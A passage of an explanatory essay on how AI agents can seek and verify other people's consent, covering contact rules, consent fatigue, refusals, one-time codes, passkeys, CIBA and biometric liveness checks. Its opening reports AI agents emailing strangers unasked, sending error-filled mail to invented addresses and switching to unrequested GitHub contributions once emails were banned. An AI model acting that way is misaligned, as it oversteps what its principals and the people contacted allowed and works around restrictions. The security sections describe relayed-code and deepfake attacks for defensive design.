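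Two other well-known programmers complained directly. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, answered "Stop." The organisers then told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and added this to the agents' standing instructions. They soon banned unrequested comments and code contributions on GitHub as well, because the agents had begun preparing those instead. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, conceded that the organisers probably should have changed the instructions sooner. In November, the organisers had reported that some agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors, and many went to addresses the agents had made up.

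The original instruction made the recipients' approval a condition of success, but the agents could seek it only after taking up someone's time. An agent given a target to meet needs a rule about whom it may contact. Willison argues that a human should always decide whether to contact a stranger. That seems too strict for a hotel that invites enquiries, but right for people who have neither contacted the principal nor published an address for enquiries.

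### Fatigue and pressure

In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. Of the survey respondents, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

The design of a request also affects whether people agree to it. In a 2020 experiment with 40 people, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject" button from the first screen of a cookie banner raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing detailed choices on that screen lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but Christine Utz and colleagues found something similar in a 2019 study of more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors accepted tracking more often when they had a single yes-or-no choice than when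 they could choose by category.

Users of AI agents also approve most permission prompts. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of them. These users weren't necessarily careless, since most of the proposed actions may have been fine. But in February the company had reported that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that some were watching it work instead of approving each step.

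All these people were deciding about their own devices. Ben might read a request from Ana's agent more carefully because it is unusual, or less carefully because he gains little from the agent. He may also have ten friends whose agents send him requests, and no agent would have a record of how many he had already answered that day.

Pressure is a separate problem from fatigue. In two experiments published in 2019, Roseanna Sommers and Vanessa Bohns asked people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over for a search in another room. In the first, 100 of 103 people complied, although most of those who only imagined the request thought that a reasonable person would refuse. In the second, telling participants that they could say no did not significantly reduce compliance. An agent should still tell Ben that he may refuse, but telling him won't make the choice free if refusing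 is awkward or would leave him worse off.

### Batching and standing preferences

An agent can interrupt people less by putting several questions into one message, but it should let them answer each one separately. If it asks Ben about his passport number, a shared room and a non-refundable deposit all at once and accepts only a single "yes", he may agree to the deposit just to get his ticket. The cookie studies suggest that people agree to less when they can answer each part separately, so a bundled "yes" probably includes things they would have refused.

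A standing preference saves more effort. Ben could tell the agent that it may give his passport number to the airline for any trip with Ana that he has confirmed. This is still specific, because he has named the data, the kind of recipient and the occasion. Telling the agent to "use my details whenever you need to" would be too vague. It would repeat the mistake in Robb's "always allow" setting, this time with the data of someone who isn't even the agent's user.

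Standing preferences can also become outdated. Jenkins and colleagues observe that the same authorization may carry a different weight today than yesterday, even for an apparently identical task. The agent should therefore tell Ben each time it relies on the preference, and let it expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year. It shouldn't use standing preferences for acts like committing Carla's money, because she needs to judge the amount and the terms. She could set a spending limit in advance, but the agent should still ask her before making a non-refundable payment.

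### Silence, partial agreement and refusal

If Ben doesn't answer, the agent must not send the number. A read receipt isn't consent, since it shows only that somebody opened the message. The agent has to decide before it writes whether it is giving notice or asking for consent. If it asks for consent and gets no reply, it can't then treat the request as a notice.

One reminder is reasonable between people who know each other, because Ben may have missed the message. The agent should send it only if Ana has approved it and there is still time to decide. It should not remind strangers.

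People often agree to only part of a request. In one version of the Facebook example by Apeiron and colleagues, Facebook asks to scan a photo both to suggest a tag and to collect biometric data, and the user agrees only to the tag. Facebook can then scan the photo for that purpose alone, but if it insists on both, it gets no consent at all. If Ben writes "fine, but don't store it", the agent must either meet that condition or tell him that it can't and not use the number. If he replies with a question such as "which airline?", he hasn't consented yet, so the agent should answer and wait.

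A refusal ends the matter, and Ben doesn't have to explain it. The agent must not look for the number in another email or get Carla to persuade him. Developers have to design for this deliberately, because software normally retries or works around a failed step, and an agent that handles "no" as an error will do the same. The agent should tell Ana only what she needs to plan, for example that Ben will enter the number himself.

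The agent may ask again only if the proposal has changed in a way that could matter to Ben, such as a different recipient or a shorter retention period, and it should point out the change. Rewording the question doesn't count as a change, and neither does starting a new session in which the agent has forgotten his answer.

### Unequal power and people who cannot consent

Suppose Ana is Ben's manager and the trip is for work. European regulators generally doubt that employees can consent freely to their employer's use of their data, because employees may worry about how a refusal will look.

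The employer can make refusal safer by offering an alternative that works equally well and by keeping individual answers from the manager. Ben could enter his number directly on the travel agency's site, so that Ana never learns whether he let the agent enter it. If the employer can't offer a real alternative, it should stop calling the answer consent and either find another justification for the act or not do it.

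Some people can't give valid consent. If Carla brings her eight-year-old daughter, the agent should ask Carla about the child's data, because neither Ana nor the child can agree to its use. Verifying that Carla is the parent is a separate step. For an adult who lacks the capacity to decide, the agent needs consent from someone with legal authority over the matter, such as a guardian. Being a relative or carer isn't necessarily enough, and authority to manage someone's money may not cover their medical information.

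The person's own wishes still count. If Carla's daughter doesn't want her photo on the group's page, the agent should leave it off even if her mother has agreed, since the trip can go ahead without it. Someone who is only asleep, drunk or on a plane will be able to answer later, so the agent should wait instead of asking a relative.

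## Verifying a reply with challenge-response

The agent receives "yes, that's fine" from Ben's account. The message could have come from Ben, somebody who picked up his phone, or a criminal who took over the account, and the agent can't tell which from the words alone. It can reduce the doubt with a challenge, which asks for something that only the holder of a particular secret, device or account should be able to supply.

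### How a challenge works

The agent's server generates an unpredictable random value, n. It stores n with the exact text of the request, m, and a deadline, and sends n to a place that Ben should control. The server accepts a reply only if it matches the n for this request, arrives before the deadline, and is the first to use n. The server marks n as used in the same step, so two copies that arrive together can't both succeed.

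Randomness stops an attacker from guessing the answer. Because each n is new and works only once, nobody can reuse Ben's reply to an old request. Storing n with m prevents a "yes" about a passport number from also authorizing a deposit. The deadline limits how long an attacker has to steal or guess the answer.

NIST, the US standards agency, sets limits for government services in *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* that an agent can also use. A random value that a device signs must have at least 64 bits. A code that a person types must have at least six digits, expire within ten minutes and work only once. Ten minutes is too short for Ben, who may not look at his phone until the next day, so the agent can keep the request open until Thursday noon and issue the challenge only when he is ready to answer.

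### What a correct reply shows

A correct reply may show that the sender controls an address, such as an email account or a phone number, or has a particular device, if the answer depends on a key stored there. It can prove that the sender is Ben only if somebody has already connected the address or device to him. Between friends, Ana has usually made that connection by writing to him there for years.

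Proof that a reply came from Ben doesn't show that he agreed to this particular act. NIST requires some authentication methods to establish "authentication intent", meaning the person must respond explicitly to each request, for example by pressing a button. This stops malicious software from using Ben's key without his knowledge. But his response shows only that he meant to authenticate, so the agent must also display the consent request where he answers it.

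### Links, codes, questions and passkeys

The weakest common challenge is a confirmation link that contains n. Opening the link shows little more than that the person can read messages sent to that address. NIST doesn't accept email for this kind of authentication, though it allows services to email a code to check that an address is valid.

Links also have a practical flaw, because many companies run security software that opens the links in incoming mail to look for malware. If opening the link counts as consent, the scanner's visit will be recorded as Ben's consent before he has seen the message. The link should therefore only display the request, and Ben should have to press a button to answer. The page must not submit an answer when it loads, because some scanners also run the page's scripts.

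A one-time code is somewhat stronger. The server texts Ben six digits, and he types them into the page that shows the request. The code has to be sent through a different channel from the one he used for his original reply. If his "yes" came from a chat account and the agent sends the code to the same account, anyone who has hijacked that account can read the code and pass the check.

Six digits allow a million codes, so an attacker with five different guesses succeeds with a probability of 5 in a million. That is negligible for Ben, but less so for a company that sends many challenges. If attackers make five guesses at each of 10,000 independent challenges, the chance that at least one succeeds is

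1 − (1 − 0.000005)^10,000 ≈ 4.9%.

NIST lets services allow up to 100 consecutive failures, a limit that balances the risk of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering locked accounts. At 100 guesses per challenge, the same calculation gives about a 63% chance of a correct guess, so a builder should choose a much lower limit. NIST also forbids services from resetting the count when they send a new code. Otherwise, an attacker could request 10,000 codes for Ben alone and have the same 4.9% chance of guessing one correctly. If each code were replaced with a random 64-bit value, 50,000 guesses would have about a 3 in a quadrillion chance of success.

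A question about shared knowledge can reveal that a stranger has Ben's unlocked phone, which a code can't. Ana might ask what went wrong on their first night in Porto. She should choose something the friends never wrote down, because someone who has taken over Ben's account can search years of messages for the answer. An agent that has read the chat is poorly placed to choose the question, because it knows mostly what the hijacker can also read. The answer must also be hard to guess. "Which of the four of us got food poisoning?" gives an impostor a one-in-four chance. Ana can't reuse a question after Ben has answered it in the chat.

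A passkey is the strongest of these methods. It is a pair of cryptographic keys. Ben's device keeps the private key, and the service he uses it with has the matching public key. To answer a challenge, Ben unlocks the private key with his fingerprint, face or PIN. His device then signs n together with the service's web domain, and the service checks the signature with the public key. Ben has no code to read out to anyone, and a fake site can't obtain a usable signature because the device selects the key by the domain it is connected to. NIST therefore classes WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, as phishing-resistant, but does not class any method in which people type codes that way.

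The signature doesn't automatically cover the text of the request, but a builder can include it by computing the challenge as c = H(n ‖ m). Here n is a random value, m is the request text, ‖ joins them, and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. If the agent's company, Larkspur, later replaced "Solano Air" with another recipient in its records, the signature would no longer match. But Ben's device shows him only a sign-in prompt, so he still has to trust that the web page displayed the same text that Larkspur hashed.

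He also needs to have a passkey with Larkspur before the agent asks. If he can create one on the spot, so can an impostor, and later signatures would show only that they were made with the same key. Phones often copy passkeys between a person's devices through a cloud account, so a signature may come from any device with access to that account.

### Asking through a provider that knows Ben

Ben may have no account with Larkspur, but he probably has one with a bank or another company that has already checked who he is. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets a service ask such a company, called an OpenID provider, to put a request to its user. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines the protocol for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards. Some vendor pages mistakenly call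 CIBA "RFC 9126", which is a different specification, Pushed Authorization Requests.

Ordinary sign-in assumes that the same person starts a request and approves it in a browser. CIBA separates the "consumption device", where the request starts, from the "authentication device", where the user approves it, and the user need not control the consumption device. For example, a bank teller can start a request that the customer approves on a phone. Larkspur could similarly start a request on Ana's behalf and have Ben approve it. If his bank were the provider, the sequence would be:

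1. Larkspur, which has already registered with the bank, sends it a request and proves its own identity. It includes exactly one hint about the user, such as Ben's phone number or a token that the bank issued for him earlier. It can also propose an expiry time.
2. The bank checks the request and looks for a customer who matches the hint. If it finds Ben, it immediately returns a request ID containing at least 128 bits of randomness, with an expiry time.
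3. The bank contacts Ben, typically through its app, authenticates him and shows him the request.
4. Ben approves or refuses.
5. Larkspur learns the result in the way it chose when it registered. It can "poll" the bank, by default no more than once every five seconds. In "ping" mode the bank notifies it that a result is ready to collect, and in "push" mode the bank delivers the result itself.
6. If Ben approved, Larkspur receives an ID token, a signed statement of who he is, and an access token, which lets it use whatever he has permitted. The request ID then stops working.

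The protocol reports refusals and delays as error codes. Developers often write software that retries after an error, which would be wrong for some of these:

| Code | What happened | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| unknown_user_id | The bank can't identify Ben from the hint | Use another method |
| authorization_pending | Ben hasn't answered yet | Wait |
| access_denied | Ben refused, or the bank blocks requests of this kind | Stop, and don't send another prompt |
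| expired_token | Ben didn't answer in time | Treat it as silence |

The specification requires a client to make a new request if the old one has expired and it still needs an answer. That is reasonable when a shopper at the till was too slow with their phone. But Ben may have ignored the prompt on purpose, so the agent should not automatically send another.

CIBA works only if Ben has enrolled with a provider that supports it and that provider has accepted Larkspur as a client. The provider must also have a device on record for the user and a way to reach it, according to *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows* by Kasselman, Fett and Skokan, which the Internet Engineering Task Force approved in 2026. An agent can't count on any of this for an arbitrary friend. CIBA also reduces privacy, because the bank learns about the trip and Larkspur learns whether Ben banks there.

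*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) recommends CIBA for agents that need their own user's approval hours or days after the original instruction. Fernandez and colleagues give the examples of a caller to a call centre, a customer in a bank branch and a shopper at a till. All these people know they started the process they are asked to approve. The protocol also allows Larkspur to ask Ben, but he didn't start anything, so his case is harder than the ones its designers had in mind.

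### Showing Ben what he is approving

CIBA's binding message is a short text that appears on both devices, such as the code W4SCT in the specification's example. A shopper checks that the phone and the till show the same code. Ben can't see a screen at Larkspur, so the agent has to send him the code in the chat and tell him to expect it in his bank's app.

The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* profile, a draft set of stricter rules for using CIBA in banking, warns that a fraudster can start a request for Ben at the same moment as the genuine one. If both ask for similar access, only comparing the codes will protect him, and people don't always compare them. For this reason, NIST no longer accepts designs in which the user compares two codes and taps "approve". It requires the user to transfer the code from one channel to the other. By that standard, Ben should have to type W4SCT into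 the bank's app rather than pick it from a short list, where he might guess.

Even when the codes match, Ben learns only that the prompt belongs to his conversation with the agent. To show him what he is permitting, the request needs structured transaction details, which are named fields that the provider can check and display. The *Financial-grade API* profile requires every request to contain either unique details of this kind or a binding message. A later standard for authorization requests, RFC 9396, defines a common format for such details. In that format, Larkspur's request might contain:

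```
{
  "type": "passport_number_disclosure",
  "recipient": "Solano Air",
  "purpose": "Issue ticket for 14 May",
  "send_after": "Thursday 12:00",
  "copy_kept_by_sender": false
}
```

The bank can turn these fields into a sentence on Ben's screen, and Larkspur can compare them with what it is about to do. But Larkspur and the bank must first agree on what the fields mean, and a bank has no obvious reason to support passport disclosures. The profile also requires clients to sign their requests, so the provider can keep evidence of exactly what they asked for.

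### Relayed codes and unwanted prompts

Most attacks on challenges work without guessing the code. For example, a criminal trying to get into Ben's email account might write to him as "Ana's assistant". The email company texts Ben a genuine code, the criminal asks him to send it "to confirm the trip", and Ben does. The code is fresh and unused, and it came from the right phone. The attack works because a typed code isn't tied to the session in which Ben thinks he is using it. A short expiry time doesn't help much, because attackers can wait to request a code until the victim has clicked on their message, as Kasselman and colleagues describe.

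Agents that ask for consent could make this attack easier, because people may get used to receiving codes sent on behalf of their friends' assistants. Ana's agent should therefore never ask Ben to send a code in a chat. He should enter it only on a page whose address he can check, and the text message containing the code should name the request the code is for. A passkey is a better defence because it doesn't depend on Ben noticing anything.

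Approval prompts are weak in a different way, because an attacker can send them without the user doing anything. In one scenario from Kasselman and colleagues, an attacker repeatedly tries to open an administration portal at night. The prompts wake the administrator, who accidentally approves one while trying to make them stop. In another, the attacker sends a single prompt to everyone on a list of a bank's customers, and a small percentage approve it. Providers can limit how many prompts they send, make "decline" as prominent as "approve", and explain who is asking and why.

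Kasselman and colleagues most want builders to include a proximity defence, such as a Bluetooth check that both devices are in the same place. This wouldn't help Ben, who may be in a different city from Ana and has never been near Larkspur's servers. They also want interfaces to tell people to decline any request that they neither started nor expected. Ben didn't start this one, so a genuine request from Ana's agent would look to him just like an attack. The agent has to write to him in the chat first so that he expects the request, and trigger the prompt only when he replies that he is ready.

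An optional CIBA feature enforces something similar. Ben can set a user code with his provider, and a client must then get the code from him before triggering each prompt. This prevents unsolicited prompts, but it also gets people used to giving secrets to their friends' software. Asking Ben whether he is ready seems the better habit, although the protocol wouldn't force an attacker to ask.

### Compromised accounts and reassigned numbers

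If an attacker controls Ben's email account, a confirmation link sent there offers no protection. The attacker may also be able to use the account to reset Ben's other passwords, or to add a new passkey to a service that lets people recover access by email. An agent can't see any of this directly, but it can notice that Ben's contact details changed shortly before he agreed to something important, and ask Ana to phone him on a number she already had.

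A more ordinary problem is that the number in Ana's contacts may be out of date. Phone companies give disconnected numbers to new customers, so a stranger may receive the code and type it correctly. In the United States, callers can check the Reassigned Numbers Database, which the Federal Communications Commission opened in November 2021. They enter the number and a date when they know it belonged to Ben. The database returns "yes", "no" or "no data", depending on whether a phone company has reported a permanent disconnection since then. Companies must leave a number unused for at least 45 days before reassigning it, which gives them time to report the disconnection.

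A "no" gives the caller some legal protection under the robocall law if the database is wrong, but it doesn't prove that Ben has the phone. He may have given it to his sister, or a fraudster may have persuaded the phone company to move his number to a new SIM card. NIST advises services to check for a recent SIM change or number transfer before they text a code. It also treats codes sent over the phone network as a restricted method whose risks an organization must explicitly accept.

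### Spoken and video challenges

If Ben answers by phone, the agent and Ana can't rely on his voice to identify him, because software can clone a voice from a short recording. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) concludes that people's judgments are too inconsistent to be a reliable test of whether speech is synthetic. Researchers have therefore tried asking callers to do things that are hard to imitate live.

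*PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, February 2024) tested challenge-response on voices. The researchers recorded 100 people performing 20 tasks, such as whispering, speaking with a cupped hand over the mouth or talking over music, and made 1.6 million cloned versions. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine recording. Guessing would score 50%. The detector scored 56.0% on ordinary speech and 88.7% on the ten most useful tasks.

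On a more difficult set of recordings, with equal numbers of fakes and genuine voices, listeners were right 72.6% of the time and the software 87.7%. Showing listeners the software's verdict raised their accuracy to 79.4%. Letting the software decide when they were unsure raised it to 84.5%, still below the software alone. When the software was wrong, its verdict misled listeners in 29.8% of cases.

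These results are probably out of date. The voice converter that Mittal and colleagues used had already defeated six of the nine challenges in an earlier study, and cloning has improved since. For calls between people who know each other, Mittal and colleagues consider calling back and asking a personal question simple precautions that often work. Ana can do both without special software.

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, October 2026) reports a newer test of video. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 in which one of two programs replaced their face with somebody else's in real time. Each volunteer first sat still for two seconds, then followed random instructions such as turning their head, smiling or covering an eye. A detector scored 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 on average while they moved, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

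Against one of the programs, the detector did worse when people put a hand over their face (0.840) than when they sat still (0.910). The researchers ran that program with a feature that keeps hands visible in front of the false face, which may explain the difference, but they didn't test the program without it. The study had only six volunteers, so the ranking of gestures is uncertain. Like the results for voices, these results suggest that a challenge can stop working when attackers update their tools.

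The complete system wrongly accepted 2.8% of the attacks (two of 72) and rejected 11.1% of the genuine sessions (four of 36). If one in every thousand people who took this test were an attacker, it would reject about 114 genuine people for each attacker it stopped. A bank might accept that for large transfers, because it can offer another check, but Ana's friends would soon stop answering her agent. Passing the test also shows only that the face is probably not a swap. The agent would need a trustworthy picture of Ben to confirm that the face is his, and it would still have to ask him about the passport number.

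### Verifying Ben's reply

Ben's "yes, that's fine" came from the account he has used with Ana for years, directly below the agent's question and before the deadline. This is fairly good evidence that whoever holds the account agreed to the request. An impostor would gain little by faking the reply, because the number goes only to Solano Air. But nobody can take the number back once it is sent, and the real Ben might have refused, so a small extra check is reasonable.

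The agent replies with a link to a page on Larkspur's site. The page repeats the request word for word above two equally prominent buttons, "Allow" and "Don't allow". Opening the page records nothing. If Ben already has a passkey with Larkspur, he uses it to sign a challenge computed from the text of the request. Otherwise, Ana confirms that his phone number is current, and Larkspur texts a six-digit code to it when he presses "Allow". He has ten minutes and five attempts to enter the code on the same page.

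CIBA would add little, because Ben can open the page on his own phone, and Kasselman and colleagues advise against cross-device protocols when one device is enough. It would be more useful if Solano Air were the provider and already had Ben's passport number in his customer account. Ben could then approve the use of the number through a prompt in the airline's app, and the agent would never have to handle it.

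A correct code shows Larkspur that somebody with access to both Ben's chat account and his phone number agreed to this disclosure. His partner could have entered it on his unlocked phone. For one passport number going to one airline, that remaining risk is acceptable, and Ana can remove most of it by calling him. If the code expires or five attempts fail, the agent doesn't have Ben's consent and must not send the passport number, but it shouldn't tell Ana that he refused. He can still enter the number on Solano's site by Friday evening. If Ana switches to another airline before Thursday noon, the agent has to ask him again, because he agreed to a request that named Solano.

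## Verifying a live person with liveness and biometric checks

Ben's partner could have typed in the code while holding his unlocked phone. To rule that out, Larkspur could ask to see Ben's face. Many banks do this when people open accounts online. The customer takes a selfie, and software checks whether it shows a live person and compares it with the photo on an identity document.

### Liveness, matching and consent

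The bank's software runs two tests on a biometric sample, a measurement of someone's body or behaviour such as a picture of a face or a recording of a voice. Liveness detection tests whether the sample comes from a live person or a fake. Matching compares the sample with a stored reference to find out whose it is. Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, calls both critical. The bank needs both because a stranger at the camera could pass the liveness test, and a printed photo of Ben could pass the matching test.

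Schuckers quotes Denning's 2001 remark that liveness matters in biometrics, not secrecy. A person's face can't work like a password because anyone who meets them can photograph it. It is useful only if the system can tell a live face from a copy.

Larkspur has no trustworthy picture of Ben to use as the reference. It could use Ana's holiday photos, but Ben didn't pose for them so that a company could measure his face, and if Ana had mislabelled one, the system would accept somebody else as Ben. It could ask him to photograph his passport, but the photo would reveal his passport number before Larkspur had confirmed whether he wanted to share it.

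Even a perfect match shows only that Ben was in front of a camera at a certain time. To link the result to his consent, Larkspur has to tie it to the text of the request, as with a passkey signature, and let him accept or refuse the request in a separate step from the scan. Otherwise, someone could take a scan Ben made to prove his age and attach it to a request he never saw.

Ben could do all this and still not have given valid consent. Firc and colleagues cite a 2024 news report about a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. The worker was a real person who intended to pay, and so would have passed a face check despite being deceived about who was on the call. Ben could likewise pass a face check while misreading the request, or while his manager stands behind the laptop waiting for him to agree.

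A trained person may notice some of this. Some identity services use "trusted referees" to help people who can't complete the usual process. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require these services to train their referees to recognise distress, confusion and coercion. Automated liveness and matching tests don't measure any of these. A referee can also miss them, especially if the pressure on Ben began before the call.

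### Active and passive checks

An active liveness check requires the person to do something in real time, such as blink, turn their head or make the random gestures used in the experiment by Firc and colleagues. A passive check analyses a picture or video that the person has already taken, according to *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026).

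Active checks take longer, and some people can't perform the movements. Passive checks are easier for the user, but they complicate consent because a company can run one on any selfie without the person noticing. The company therefore has to tell them, whereas someone told to turn their head at least knows that a check is taking place.

### Fakes at the camera and fakes in the data

In a presentation attack, somebody shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a screen or a mask. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds forged video directly to the software that checks it. A system that is good at spotting masks may still accept injected video, which has none of a mask's physical flaws.

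Different standards cover presentation attacks and injection attacks. ISO's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC 30107-3, 2023) describes how to test defences against presentation attacks and excludes everything that happens beyond the capture device. A vendor's compliance with it therefore doesn't show that its product can resist injection attacks.

Europe has a technical specification for detecting injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099. CEN, the European standards body, approved it in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years, according to its *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), excludes presentation attacks, which the ISO standard covers, but includes tests of whether a system still accepts legitimate users. These tests matter because a system could block every attack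 by rejecting everybody. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists an international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, which is still a working draft. Its publication is planned for 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

NIST's guidelines are stricter about presentation attacks than about injection. In tests that follow the ISO standard, a service that does remote biometric checks must accept fewer than 7% of impostors' presentation attacks. It must also look for signs of injection, such as a virtual camera, and test its image analysis against forged media, but NIST sets no maximum error rate for detecting injection. NIST also warns that every type of remote identity check is vulnerable to these attacks in some way, and that liveness checks alone can't stop all of them.

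Independent evidence about injection attacks is only beginning to appear. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reported in October that Idemia Public Security had blocked every attack in a laboratory assessment. This is a good result, but it applies only to the attacks the laboratory tried. Burt also reported that few face biometrics providers had confirmed compliance.

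### How often the checks are wrong

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the proportion of attacks that a liveness check accepts as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the proportion of genuine attempts that it rejects. A vendor can usually lower one rate by raising the other, so neither is very informative without the other.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 checks, of which 100 are attacks. Its system accepts 5% of the attacks and rejects 3% of the genuine people:

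| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine people | 9,603 | 297 | 9,900 |
| Attacks | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 9,608 | 392 | 10,000 |

Of the 392 people this system refuses, 297 (about 76%) are genuine. Although it catches 95% of attacks, most refusals are mistaken because there were 99 genuine people for every attacker. An agent should therefore never treat a failed check as evidence of fraud, or tell Ana that an impostor has taken over Ben's account.

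Matching adds errors of its own. NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons with the wrong person, and one false non-match in 100 comparisons with the right one. If Ben must pass both the liveness check in the example and a matcher that just meets NIST's limit, and the errors are independent, his chance of being refused is

1 − 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 4%.

### Current results for faces

The most useful recent results come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) held in 2025. Its liveness results came out in March 2026. According to Paravision (2026), a vendor that took part, testers used 645 volunteers and three phone models, and tried presentation attacks ranging from printouts to costly fakes that needed specialised hardware. The test did not cover injection attacks.

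Eighteen commercial systems took part in RIVR, six active and twelve passive. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems met the DHS limit for refusing genuine people, but only one met the limit for missing attacks. Most vendors of passive systems had apparently prioritized ease of use over security.

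Paravision made that one passive system, which missed 1.7% of attacks, rejected about 0.5% of genuine people and took 2.3 seconds. Idemia's active system was the only other entry to meet every limit. It missed 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine people and took 23 seconds on average. Another active system missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine people, slightly more than DHS allowed.

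Paravision's and Idemia's systems both passed the test, but they would wrongly refuse very different numbers of genuine people. With Paravision's rates, the company in the example would refuse about 50 genuine people and 98 attackers, so a third of its refusals would be mistakes. With Idemia's, it would refuse about 475 genuine people, and 83% of its refusals would be mistakes.

DHS tested matching separately, with 1,632 volunteers and sixteen vendors. Ten systems met all of its minimum thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that, for the median system, false matches were about eleven times more common between demographically similar people than between random pairs. This is a problem for an agent dealing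 with friends and families, because Ben's brother may be the person most likely, after Ben's partner, to be holding his phone.

These figures will soon be out of date. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) describes a next round with tougher data and a deepfake detection test. DHS published the 2025 results without vendors' names, so buyers have had to rely on the companies that chose to identify themselves, and these tend to be the ones that did well. DHS plans to name vendors starting with the third round.

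### Lighting, phones and the people refused

Ben would take the test wherever he was, perhaps in a dark bedroom. To measure how much this matters, Howard and colleagues photographed 634 volunteers in September 2024 with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine people. The researchers counted a system as good enough if it rejected fewer than 3% on every phone.

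Seven of the nine systems met this standard in office lighting with staff guiding the volunteers. Four met it when volunteers used an app by themselves, and only one met it in dim light. In the worst case, one system rejected nobody in office lighting but 66% of people who used an iPhone in dim light. It rejected 4% with the Samsung phone in the same light. Overall, the choice of phone mattered almost as much as the choice of vendor.

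The software may have improved since 2024. The study also included no attacks, so it doesn't show which systems were secure. But Howard and colleagues warn that companies whose systems refuse too many customers may loosen the settings and then miss more attacks, even in good light.

According to Paravision, DHS found that some active systems made more errors with older users. Paravision benefits from this claim because it sells a passive system, but the finding is plausible, since active checks require users to follow instructions quickly.

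The evidence on skin tone is older. Kaniz Fatima and colleagues tested five commercial identity services in 2024 and found that one wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often. Another wrongly rejected about 10.5% of people, with no significant difference between groups. Howard and colleagues measured their volunteers' skin tone but did not report error rates by skin tone. NIST now requires that a matching system perform at most 25% worse for any demographic group than for the whole population, so a system that fails to recognise 0.6% of people overall may fail for at most 0.75% of any group.

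NIST requires services to consider groups defined by sex, age and skin tone, but not disability, and none of these tests gives error rates for disabled people. A blind person may struggle to centre their face on the screen, and someone with limited movement may be unable to turn their head. NIST includes people with disabilities among those who may need a trusted referee. A builder who uses a face check therefore needs to give people another way to answer that doesn't add days of delay.

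### Voices

Public evidence on voice checks is weaker. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, published in March 2025, Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online during 2024. Open-source audio detectors scored 48% lower on a standard accuracy measure than they had on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts. Both cloning and detection have changed since, so these results don't show how well a current product works.

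A voice check's laboratory score can be badly misleading. Before relying on one of these checks, a builder should ask for an independent test from the past few months that used current cloning tools and compressed audio from real phone calls. Without such a test, a voice match is at most a weak additional sign, and it shouldn't authorise anything the agent couldn't already do.

### The check itself can require consent

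Larkspur would be collecting Ben's biometric data to find out whether he consents to something else. The GDPR treats biometric data processed to uniquely identify someone as special category data, like Dev's health remark. An ordinary photo of a face counts as biometric data only once software turns the face into measurements for matching. A liveness test that isn't used to identify anyone may fall outside the stricter rules for special categories, but the video is still personal data.

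Larkspur would almost certainly need Ben's explicit consent to match his face, since none of the other exceptions suits a holiday booking. That consent is freely given only if he can decline the scan and still answer another way. But if Larkspur can act on an answer given that way, it will struggle to explain why it needed to scan his face.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that included an exception for verifying someone's identity when the biometric data, or the means of checking it, stays under that person's sole control. The amendments are not yet law. Phones already work roughly this way when they unlock a passkey, comparing the face with a template stored on the device. But if Ben's partner has also enrolled a face on Ben's phone, the signature looks the same whichever of them unlocks the passkey.

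Illinois has the best-known American biometric privacy law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a private company collects a person's voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry, it must tell them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release, which can be signed electronically. The release must come from the person or their legally authorised representative, so Ana can't sign for Ben. The company must also publish a retention policy and destroy the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company if that is sooner.

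People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother had bought her fourteen-year-old son a season pass, and the amusement park took his thumbprint when he collected the pass on a school trip. Neither the mother nor the son had signed a release. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a person can sue over such a violation without showing further harm.

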